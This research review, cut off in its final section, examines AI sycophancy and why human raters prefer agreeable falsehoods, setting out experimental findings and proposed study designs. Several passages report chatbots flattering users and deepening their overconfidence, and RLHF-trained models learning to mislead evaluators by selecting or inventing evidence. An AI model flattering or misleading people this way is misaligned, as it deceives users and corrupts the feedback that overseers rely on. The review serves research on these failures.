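Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

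In all three experiments, people rated the agreeable replies as better, by about half a point to nearly one point on a seven-point scale. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Their sense of being right was 25% higher with the agreeable chatbot than with the disapproving one in the live conversations, and 43% and 62% higher in the imagined disputes. So people enjoyed the agreement and, to a considerable extent, believed it.

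A warm style does not explain this. In one experiment, researchers gave half of the replies a friendly, human tone and the other half a neutral, machine-like one. The tone did not significantly affect how good people thought the reply was or how right they felt. However, telling people they did nothing wrong is kind even in a neutral tone.

The effect on belief was larger for imagined disputes, where participants had no reputation to protect, than for their own. If people believed the chatbot mainly because they wanted to be right, one would expect the opposite. The comparison is imperfect, since people have usually made up their minds about their own disputes and are harder to persuade, but a simpler explanation also fits. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and a reader who hears only one side of a dispute will naturally lean towards it.

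Failure to notice the flattery probably played a part too. Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective," "fair" or "honest," and those who thought their chatbot was more objective were more strongly affected. They thought they were getting an impartial opinion and had not decided to accept flattery.

### Agreeable chatbots and politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar in politics, where one would expect motivated belief to be strongest. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press's *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first said how much they supported a policy, such as gun control, and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chatbots.

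People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and chose to talk to the agreeable ones. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made their opinions more extreme and more certain, and a conversation with a disagreeable one did the reverse. One-sided facts caused the change in opinion, but people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them. A chatbot could presumably have either effect without the other.

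*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even a perfectly rational user would grow overconfident after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. This weakens the case that people's beliefs change mainly because of what they want to be true. Suppose you ask a friend whether your suspicion about a colleague is right, without knowing that the friend always looks for evidence on your side. You would be right to take each new piece of evidence seriously, but you would end up too sure because you wrongly assumed the friend was looking impartially.

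Participants misjudged the chatbots' bias in a lopsided way, seeing the agreeable ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This looks like the harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence that Lord and his colleagues found, and it is the best sign of motivated reasoning in these experiments. But even without motivated reasoning, people who are confident of a fact will think less of a source that denies it. Either way, the effect would distort preference data, because a rater who thinks a correction is biased will mark it down while sincerely trying to reward the more truthful answer.

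### Feeling understood

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (May 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a rater's task. They asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user. All three had the same instructions about tone. Participants then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

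People chose the agreeable chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

This looks much more like enjoyment than belief, and another of the project's five studies supports this reading. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot rated it higher than a neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. In a three-week experiment, the agreeable chatbot didn't leave people significantly more certain of their views than the neutral one did. In a further study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not increase how much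 they blamed the other person in a conflict.

That last result is a useful check on the finding by Cheng and colleagues. They compared agreement only with disapproval, so some of the difference they found may have come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves rather than agreeable replies making them surer.

People's own explanations of their choices have limits. An unconscious motive won't appear in a list of reasons, and someone who wanted to be right might sincerely say that they wanted to be understood. But Ibrahim and colleagues show how hard it may be to separate agreement from warmth. The chatbots had the same instructions about tone, yet people felt more understood by the one that agreed. A correction rewritten in a friendlier voice may therefore still leave people feeling less understood than the agreeable answer would.

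### The dislike of being challenged

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

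The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions. Participants found the accurate version the least respectful and the least satisfying. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. People also trusted it less than the baseline.

But the sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline. If people simply wanted as much agreement as possible, the strongly sycophantic version should have done best. The baseline may already have been agreeable enough, since it sided with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of test questions. Or people may dislike being challenged more than they want agreement, which would fit the finding that raters in the preference datasets avoided inappropriate pushback at least as much as they favoured inappropriate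 agreement.

Agreement showed little sign of changing people's minds. They changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. The accurate version did make some people less confident, in 14% of its discussions compared with 4% of the baseline's. Losing confidence is unpleasant, which could explain part of the low scores.

The experiments support less than the title may suggest. Naveed and Fain point out that they did not vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. The policy questions were whether social media companies should moderate more strictly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. None of these has a correct answer that a participant could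 have rejected, and the same is largely true of the disputes and personal problems in the other experiments. Someone who is annoyed to hear the case against a four-day week might still want the truth on a factual question.

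## Honest error, and how to tell the three causes apart

A rater can want the truth, read both answers closely and still pick the one that says knuckle cracking causes arthritis, because they don't know the claim is false. Psychologists arguing over inattention and motivated belief often overlook this rater. Pennycook and Rand leave some room for honest error in their review, which links poor truth discernment to careless reasoning, a lack of relevant knowledge and the habit of trusting what sounds familiar. The knuckle claim is much more familiar than the studies that contradict it.

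### Convincing falsehoods on hard questions

The misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes fairly close to isolating honest error. The crowdworkers had not voiced the misconception themselves, so they had no claim of their own to defend, and the researchers asked them only which answer was better. Sharma and colleagues expected them to judge more reliably than the user who had voiced the misconception.

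The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, how likely each was to be true. The claim that 5G caused the coronavirus is at the easiest level, and the knuckle claim is at the third. The hardest level includes the claims that the sun looks yellow from space and that a probability density can never exceed one. Raters' preference for the correction weakened as difficulty rose.

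Raters did better on the 5G item than on the one about probability densities, so at least some of them were trying to judge truth. On the hard items, even a rater who pays full attention is less sure that the correction is truer. Motivated belief is also an unlikely explanation for many of these errors, since hardly anyone wants probability densities to stay below one. People are more likely to want some other claims to be true, such as the claim that moderate wine drinking is good for you. Sharma and colleagues broke down the errors by difficulty and by rater, but not by whether people would like the claim to be true, which could be done with little extra work using the same data.

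The researchers used difficulty as a rough guide to how likely a person was to believe each claim, but they did not ask the raters what they believed. The data therefore can't distinguish a rater who had always thought the sun was yellow from one who had no view and was persuaded by a well-written paragraph. Later writers sometimes overlook this limitation. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct clinical condition, cites the work as showing that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, regardless of the facts. That reading fits the HH-RLHF regression a little better, because those crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, though not always sincerely.

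The experiment is three years old, and a version of Claude 1.3 wrote its falsehoods. A current model given the same instructions to deceive could presumably write more convincing ones. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the 266 statements may be true, in which case a vote for the supposed falsehood would be correct.

They suggest collecting more people's judgments on each pair, which helps only where most people are right. If five independent raters each pick the falsehood 20% of the time, the majority picks it about 6% of the time. If they each pick it 60% of the time, the majority picks it 68% of the time. Quality checks that measure only agreement would miss a popular misconception, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar point about tired or strained raters, whose shared bias can also pass such checks.

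### Evaluators with money at stake

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, went further in ruling out the other causes. They hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, as evaluators. For each question, an evaluator saw a long passage, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Evaluators earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They therefore had a reason to look for the correct answer, and presumably did not care which one it was.

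The researchers compared a small language model before and after RLHF. In one version, the reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes. RLHF barely improved the language model's accuracy, but evaluators approved 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47%. In another version, the reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the approval rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%.

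For these figures, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so its wrong answer was the same both times and only the argument had changed. The evaluators used their full three minutes in both cases. In a parallel test, ten students approved 30% of the faulty programs that a model wrote before training and 48% of those it wrote after, although they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the models were better at selecting or inventing evidence and at keeping an argument consistent.

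The time limit probably caused many of the evaluators' errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read properly in three minutes. The errors were honest, but the researchers had given the evaluators little chance to find the truth.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticized this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the original code cut the passages so short during training that, in about 86% to 88% of examples, the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could not reward correctness, only arguments that sounded good. The original team told them that the limited information was part of the design. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller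 changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

This criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It weakens the finding about the evaluators much less. They approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers despite paying attention and having no stake. But those answers did not flatter anyone's beliefs, so the study tested persuasion in general. It did not measure how much worse people do when a persuasive falsehood also flatters their beliefs.

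### Instructions that invite the falsehood

Some raters pick the agreeing answer because that is the right response to the question they were asked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tests how well chatbots use what they remember about a person, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding requests on behalf of a described user, and the researchers told them that correctness was not the criterion. Both questions make sense for those projects, but if the user in the prompt is attached to the knuckle story, a conscientious rater who asks what this user would like may well choose the answer that repeats it.

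A developer who later treats this rater's label as a judgment of general quality is making a mistake, but the rater has made no error about the facts.

Sharma and colleagues found a hint that such information gets into reward models. Before each conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asked for factual accuracy and polite correction. When the preference model behind Claude 2 then picked the best of up to 4,096 answers, it chose fewer falsehoods than it did without the added exchange. Raters, whose choices were part of the model's training data, may also have given truth more weight when users asked for it, but the model could have learned this from the AI judgments it was also trained on.

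### A rational reason to trust agreement

Sincere prior beliefs can lead a careful rater to choose the falsehood, which looks very much like wishful thinking. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) present an economic model of how such beliefs affect trust in news. Their reader doesn't know how good a source is and follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. When the source reports what she already expected, she concludes that it is probably a good one.

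A rater can lose trust in a chatbot that corrects her without wanting her belief to be true. Suppose she is 80% sure that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good source that is right 90% of the time or a useless one that is right half the time. She expects a good source to agree with her with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and a useless one with probability 0.5. If the chatbot agrees with her, her estimate of the chance that it is good rises from 50% to $0.74/(0.74+0.5)$, or 60%. If it disagrees, her estimate falls to 34%.

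In a mixed pair she sees both claims together. Her odds that cracking causes arthritis become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times L$$

where $p$ is her earlier belief and $L$ measures how strongly the two answers together support the claim. If both seem equally convincing, $L$ is 1, and she remains 80% sure of the falsehood. Because she started at 4 to 1, the correction's case has to look more than four times as strong as the other before she should switch. A short, polite correction with no evidence is unlikely to manage that. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the bias is less severe when people receive independent evidence about what is true, which for a rater would mean being able to look things up.

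Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the usual experiments can't separate honest error from motivated reasoning. Researchers show people welcome or unwelcome evidence and compare how partisans react, but partisans differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want. In the old death-penalty experiment, for example, students who supported the death penalty probably already thought it deterred murder, so they had fair reason to suspect the methods of a study that found otherwise. Prior beliefs probably don't explain everything in politics, since Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's expectations and most of the effect remained.

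People usually hope that what they believe is true, but not always. Someone who has cracked their knuckles for thirty years may believe that the habit causes arthritis and very much hope that it doesn't. This rater will favour the answer that says it does if they choose by prior belief, and the correction if they choose by what they hope. Claims that people believe and dread are therefore unusually useful for telling honest error from motivated belief, and a list of common health fears should supply plenty.

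In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths used a task that gave people almost no reason to want a particular answer to be true. They asked 557 people to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, said how likely it was to be correct, and got a new example from a chatbot.

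| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave examples that fitted the person's guess | 8% | +10 |
| Behaved as GPT-5.1 does by default | 6% | +5 |
| Gave examples that broke the person's guess | 14% | −21 |
| Gave random examples of the true rule | 30% | −57 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as much harm as the one instructed to confirm. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, so its fall in confidence is somewhat uncertain. Batista and Griffiths prove that when many rational people each see examples drawn to fit their own guess, each person grows surer of that guess, but on average the spread of guesses does not change. For preference data, this matters most when the user is also the rater. By the tenth turn of a conversation, a user may sincerely hold a belief far more firmly than at the start because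 earlier answers agreed with it, and will then judge the next pair of answers in light of that belief.

A rater who checked every sentence of an answer would not always find the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a model chatbot that, in each round, reports whichever piece of evidence most raises the user's confidence in what they just said. The chatbot can invent the evidence, but it can also choose a true fact and leave out the others.

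### Equal discernment with unequal thresholds

A small example shows how truth discernment can completely miss a bias towards congenial claims. Take a person who accepts these shares of the claims they see:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Uncongenial | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Discernment is the same in both rows, yet this person believes twice as many falsehoods when they are congenial.

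Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals, describes the pattern with two numbers. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues applied it to false news. If $h$ is the share of true claims that a person accepts and $f$ the share of false ones, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(h) - z(f), \qquad \text{threshold} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(h) + z(f)]$$

where $z$ turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity is how well the person tells true from false. The threshold is how true a claim has to seem before the person accepts it. Here sensitivity is 1.1 for both kinds of claim, but the threshold is −0.29 for congenial claims and +0.29 for uncongenial ones.

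Bertram Gawronski raised this objection to Pennycook and Rand's review in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*. Pennycook and Rand had found that people were slightly better at telling true news from false when it suited their own side, and had counted this better discernment as evidence against political bias. Gawronski replied that bias means accepting whatever suits your side and rejecting whatever doesn't, true or false, which need not affect discernment. By that measure, bias was the biggest effect in their own data. Across the pooled studies, the effect of political fit on belief was about 0.70 in standardized units, compared with about 0.45 for the effect of reflection on discernment. He added that reflection does not seem to reduce this bias.

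Pennycook and Rand replied to Gawronski in *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021). They welcomed his acceptance of their central claims that reflective people are better at telling real news from fake, whichever side a headline favours, and that partisan differences need not come from motivated reasoning. They prefer to call the partisan difference an "effect of political concordance", which doesn't presume a cause, and Gawronski grants that purely cognitive processes could produce it. He is right about the measure, but it can't reveal a motive, as Pennycook and Rand argue.

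The percentages in the table can arise without a motive. A person with this sensitivity would produce exactly those percentages if they sincerely expected 58% of congenial claims and 42% of uncongenial ones to be true, and made as few mistakes as possible. That difference in expectation is mild, and many people with no wish about which claims are true would have a larger one.

We can use the same numbers to predict choices in mixed pairs if we assume that raters weigh each claim as they would on its own. With no difference in threshold, a rater with a sensitivity of 1.1 picks the falsehood in about 22% of pairs. Adding the threshold difference raises this to 36% when the falsehood is congenial and the truth is not. On hard questions, where sensitivity might be only 0.4, the same difference raises it from 39% to 55%. Raters pick the falsehood in most such pairs once they accept congenial false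 claims more often than uncongenial true ones. A developer who screened raters only for discernment would not detect the effect of the threshold difference.

### What each cause predicts

Inattention, motivated belief and honest error produce identical labels, so researchers have to change the conditions and see whether the labels change. The table gives the expected effect of each change on how often raters pick the agreeable falsehood, assuming only one cause is responsible.

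| Change | Inattention | Motivated belief | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | Falls | Little change, or rises if the wish is strong | Little change |
| Payment for the true answer | Falls | Small fall, unless the money outweighs the wish | Little change if raters can't look anything up |
| Extra time | Falls, if raters use it to read on | Little change, since time also helps them build a case | Little change, unless the answers contain clues that take time to find |
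| Access to sources | Little change, unless something prompts raters to look | Some fall, limited by one-sided searching | Large fall, if the sources settle the question |
| Raters who don't share the belief | No change | Large fall | Large fall if prior belief caused the error, none if persuasive writing did |
| Better reasoners | Falls | No fall, or a rise if Kahan is right | Falls only if they also know more |

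None of these changes can identify the cause by itself. If an accuracy prompt fails, for instance, the raters may already have been paying attention, and either wanted the falsehood to be true or didn't know it was false. Giving the same raters sources would help separate those two explanations, but using raters who don't share the belief would not, because they would have neither the wish nor the mistaken belief.

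The prediction about better reasoners comes from the old dispute, and *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) sets out both sides. Testing it on raters is complicated because people who reason well also tend to know more. An experimenter would have to measure knowledge separately or use claims so obscure that no rater knows the answer.

These columns don't cover raters who knowingly pick the falsehood because it is kinder or because their instructions were to choose the answer the user would like. The simplest way to find them is to ask raters, after they choose, which answer is true.

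### The author-coupling conjecture

If raters' own beliefs cause much of the bias, the bias should depend heavily on whether raters wrote the prompts themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture on this basis that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophancy. A sincere author always shares the belief in the prompt, while an independent rater shares it only as often as people in the rater pool do.

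Suppose raters who share a misconception pick the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and raters who don't share it pick that answer 25% of the time. With author-coupled labelling the agreeing answer wins 70% of mixed pairs. With independent raters it depends on how common the misconception is:

| Share of raters who hold the misconception | Agreeing answer wins | Gap in reward score |
|---|---|---|
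| 10% | 30% | −0.87 |
| 30% | 39% | −0.47 |
| 56% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 61% | +0.45 |
| Author-coupled (100%) | 70% | +0.85 |

With these invented figures, independent labelling would penalise agreement with most misconceptions instead of rewarding it. The exceptions would be the most popular misconceptions, which might well include the knuckle claim.

A reasonable objection to the conjecture is that a prompt's author often has a practical reason to want the truth. Someone asking about their own medicine will suffer if the answer is wrong, whereas a paid stranger won't. If that concern were strong enough, author-coupled labels could be more truthful than a stranger's. Data from Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts, don't support this view, because the preference for agreement there grew as the stakes rose.

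Existing datasets can't settle the matter. The two author-coupled datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied favoured agreement more than Community Alignment did, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to author coupling.

Independent raters may also disagree with a prompt's author simply because they misread what the author thinks. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outsiders labelled the emotions in posts that the writers had already labelled. Their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A belief about knuckles is easier to recognise than a mood, but many prompts only hint at what the user thinks. If outsiders miss the hint, they will reward agreement less often for a reason unrelated to their own beliefs.

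### An experiment that crosses the two beliefs

To test the conjecture properly, an experimenter would have to vary the user's belief and the rater's belief separately. The experimenter could write two answers of matched length and tone, one saying that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the other saying that it doesn't. There would also be two prompts, one from a user who thinks it causes arthritis and one from a user who thinks it doesn't. Raters who believe the claim and raters who reject it would each see one of the prompts, chosen at random, with the same two answers below it.

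A simple formula describes the results:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{picks the falsehood})}{P(\text{picks the truth})} = \alpha + \beta u + \gamma b$$

Here $u$ is +1 if the user states the falsehood and −1 if the user states the truth, and $b$ is the same for what the rater believes. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the user's belief pulls on the choice, $\gamma$ how strongly the rater's own belief does, and $\alpha$ how well the falsehood does when those two pulls cancel out. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, raters would pick the falsehood this often:

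| | Rater believes the falsehood | Rater believes the truth |
|---|---|---|
| User states the falsehood | 50% | 23% |
| User states the truth | 40% | 17% |

A persuasive falsehood raises all four figures. If raters use agreement as a cue without thinking about truth, or choose what they think the user would like, the top row will be higher than the bottom row and the columns will be alike. If raters judge the content in light of their own beliefs, the left column will be higher than the right. Actual results will probably mix these patterns, and the formula gives the size of each.

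A further group would write their own prompts before rating the answers, and would be compared with independent raters who hold the same belief and see the same prompts. If the prompt writers pick the falsehood more often, shared belief can't explain the difference, and a likely reason is that they don't want to have been wrong in the prompt. If both groups pick it equally often, author-coupled labelling matters only because it guarantees a rater who shares the user's belief.

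The list of claims should include some that people believe but dread, because comparing the columns can't distinguish a wish from a sincere belief. Researchers could also give half of the raters access to sources. If access removes most of the difference between the columns, the raters mainly lacked information. If the difference remains despite good sources, that would suggest a motive, especially if it disappears on the dreaded claims.

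Experimenters can assign prompts at random but not beliefs, and people who accept the knuckle story may differ from those who reject it in education and many other ways. Each rater should judge many claims, some they believe and some they don't, so that experimenters can compare choices made by the same person. The 266 misconceptions would be a good starting point. Experimenters should ask raters about their beliefs at least a few days beforehand, among unrelated questions. Asking just before the rating task would work as an accuracy prompt and could remove the inattention that the experiment is supposed to measure.

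The experiment would need to be fairly large. With 1,330 judgments, as many as Sharma and colleagues collected, it would detect a difference of 8 percentage points between two halves of the data about four times in five. Detecting a 5-point difference equally often would take more than 3,000 judgments, and still more because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

Showing the same rater the same answers under both prompts would require fewer raters, but raters are not very consistent even when the prompt stays the same. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments three days later, they favoured the same answer 74% of the time if their first preference had been strong and 59% if it had been slight. A comparison group that sees the same prompt twice would show how many changes of mind to expect by chance.

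## Accuracy prompts and payment for accuracy

An accuracy prompt makes people think about truth before they choose, without telling them what is true. After a prompt, a rater who already doubts that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may act on that doubt, but a rater who believes the claim learns nothing new. Paying for correct answers also gives people a reason to want the right answer. Researchers have mostly tested both methods on news headlines, so the results may not apply to raters.

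### One question before a list of headlines

In the usual experiment, half of the participants first rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare another study. All participants then say how likely they would be to share a series of political headlines, half of them false. Pennycook and colleagues ran this experiment twice, with 727 and then 780 Mechanical Turk workers. The opening question lowered willingness to share false headlines by 5.5 and 5.8 points on a 100-point scale and left willingness to share true ones almost unchanged, so the gap between the two roughly doubled.

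In a third experiment, with 1,268 people matched to the US population, some participants instead rated how funny a headline was. This didn't produce the effect, so evaluating a headline isn't enough on its own. Asking people how important it was to share only accurate news did produce it.

The accuracy question did not change how much people said they cared about accuracy, which fits the idea that it shifted their attention without changing their values. It also worked better on headlines that suited their politics. That is encouraging for anyone worried about agreeable falsehoods, but people shared more of those headlines to begin with, so there was more sharing to prevent.

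The question did most to discourage sharing of the least believable headlines. Across headlines, the size of the effect correlated with how accurate other people had judged them to be (0.61 to 0.71 in the three experiments). A prompt would therefore probably do little against a plausible falsehood like the knuckle story.

### The Twitter experiment

Pennycook and colleagues also tested the question outside a survey. They sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Each message asked the user how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. The researchers randomized the date of each message, then compared what recipients shared in the next 24 hours with what users who had not yet received a message shared.

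Before receiving the message, these users linked to news sites with an average quality score of 0.34, on a scale where Infowars scored 0.02 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The message raised the average by 0.007. Pennycook and colleagues estimated the improvement at 4.8% on days when people would have tweeted anyway. These changes are small, but many users probably never read the message, and the researchers could not tell who had.

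The improvement came from retweets without comment. When people wrote something of their own, the message made no clear difference, presumably because they were already paying more attention. Clicking on one of two chatbot answers is more like retweeting without comment, so a prompt may have a larger effect on raters who only click than on raters who have to explain each choice.

### Replications, partisans and fading

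Pennycook and Rand later pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) reports that accuracy prompts increased sharing discernment, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72%. The percentage is large because the gap started small, growing from about 5 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale. Willingness to share false headlines fell by about a tenth.

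An independent replication found weaker evidence for the effect. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated an experiment on COVID-19 headlines in which the prompt had nearly tripled discernment. Their first 701 participants showed no effect. They then recruited 882 more, following the replication project's rules, and in the combined sample discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it. They did not correct for testing twice, and a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for an effect. Still, the estimated effect was in the same direction as the original, and the prompt again worked best on headlines that looked false.

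Prompts may also work less well on some partisans. Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, though the difference between the two groups was not significant and could be chance. In the 20 pooled experiments, prompts worked less well for Republicans on Mechanical Turk, but this difference was not reliable in more nationally representative samples. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), cites a study in which prompts had no effect on US conservatives and Spanish far-right voters. Prompts probably help most partisans a little and some committed ones not at all.

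How quickly the effect fades matters more for raters, who may judge hundreds of pairs. The two teams' data on this are much alike, though their conclusions seem to differ. Roozenbeek and colleagues saw a hint that the effect shrank over 30 headlines, and the pooled experiments contained a similar hint, but both narrowly missed statistical significance. In the pooled experiments, the prompt widened the gap between true and false headlines by 6.5 points over the first four headlines and by 4.5 points over the rest. So the effect seems to weaken early but partly persist for at least 20 or 30 judgments. A rater might make 500 judgments, but no one in these experiments made that many. Repeating the prompt might help, but according to the APA statement, nudges seem to weaken the more often people see them.

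Accuracy prompts may not work on the least attentive people. In eight of the pooled experiments, the prompts had no significant effect on participants who failed most of the attention checks. Roozenbeek and colleagues found, if anything, the opposite, though that pattern could be chance. A prompt can only work if it is read, and a rater who clicks through pairs as fast as possible may not read it.

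### What a prompt might do to labels

Experiments on headline sharing suggest roughly how large the effect on raters might be. One accuracy prompt at the start cut the sharing of false headlines by about 10%, while having participants rate every headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it cut false sharing by 51%. A single prompt therefore achieves perhaps a fifth of what full attention would, although the two figures come from different experiments.

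Answers flagged for inappropriate agreement won 58% of the relevant pairs in HH-RLHF. The table shows how that figure would change under three assumptions about its cause, if one prompt made a fifth of inattentive choices attentive and a truth question on every pair made all of them attentive.

| Assumed cause of the 58% | No prompt | One prompt | Truth question on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly inattention | 58% | 50% | 20% |
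| Inattention and false beliefs | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| False beliefs only | 58% | 58% | 58% |

(Inattentive raters pick the falsehood 70% of the time. In the first row they make 76% of the choices and attentive raters pick the falsehood 20% of the time. In the second row they make 40% of the choices and attentive raters pick it half the time.)

Even the weak prompt could help, because training amplifies small differences. In the earlier worked example, a model that started at 30% agreement ended at about 68% when raters preferred the falsehood in 58% of mixed pairs. With one prompt, the first row's figure is 50.4% before rounding, and the model would end at about 32%. In the second row, one prompt would reduce final agreement only to about 61%. Prompts don't help if false beliefs are the whole problem.

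### Paying people to be right

Steve Rathje and colleagues offered Americans up to a dollar for judging 16 political headlines correctly. In four experiments with 3,364 people, payment narrowed the partisan gap in belief by about 30%.

Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that suited the other side. In the first experiment, unpaid participants accepted 38% of these and paid participants 52%. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, including those that suited the reader's own side. Payment could still help in a mixed pair, because the correction is an unwelcome truth, and raters are more likely to choose it if they find it more believable, even if the falsehood looks as good as before.

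Encouraging accuracy without payment also helped. In the fourth experiment, some participants read a short text about how much people value accuracy and learned that they would get feedback on their answers. They accepted 44% of the unwelcome true headlines, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among those who were paid.

In the second experiment, Rathje and colleagues paid some participants for predicting which headlines their own party would like, some for accuracy, some for both, and others nothing. They scored truth discernment as the number of true headlines accepted minus the number of false ones accepted, with eight headlines of each kind. People paid for accuracy alone scored 3.0 and unpaid people 2.0. People paid for both scored 2.4, which was significantly worse than those paid for accuracy alone and not significantly better than those paid nothing. Developers who ask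 raters to judge both what the user would like and what is true put them in a similar position.

### Why payment does not reveal the cause

Paying people for correct answers makes them try harder, so better answers don't prove that they already knew the truth or had been believing what suited them. Rathje's paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline. Someone who follows the party line out of laziness, not because they want to believe it, would do better after a longer look.

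An experiment on scientific claims makes this explanation more plausible. Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024), in *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*, showed 3,999 people in Britain one science-themed Facebook post each and asked how scientifically valid it was. They chose unfamiliar posts, mostly on subjects that don't divide the public, so most participants probably had little stake in the answer. Doubling the fee for a correct judgment raised average accuracy from 3.87 to 4.22 on a six-point scale. Telling people that about seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly raised it less, to 4.01. Accuracy didn't change significantly when the researchers told people that later participants would see their judgments.

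So payment improves judgment even where motivated belief is unlikely. People offered money were also 4 percentage points more likely to say they had looked things up, while the other incentives had no such effect. But this can't account for much of the gain. People who searched scored about half a point higher than people who didn't, so 4 more searchers in every 100 would add only about 0.02 to the average, out of a gain of 0.35. Most of the improvement must have come from reading or thinking more carefully, or from unreported searches.

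### Claims that nobody has seen before

Payment has less effect when people can't know the answer. For *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) wrote 20 short messages about politically sensitive findings from academic journals and altered half of them to contradict the research. Few of the 1,344 American participants could have seen these claims before. They had to "share" a message if they thought it was true and "discard" it otherwise.

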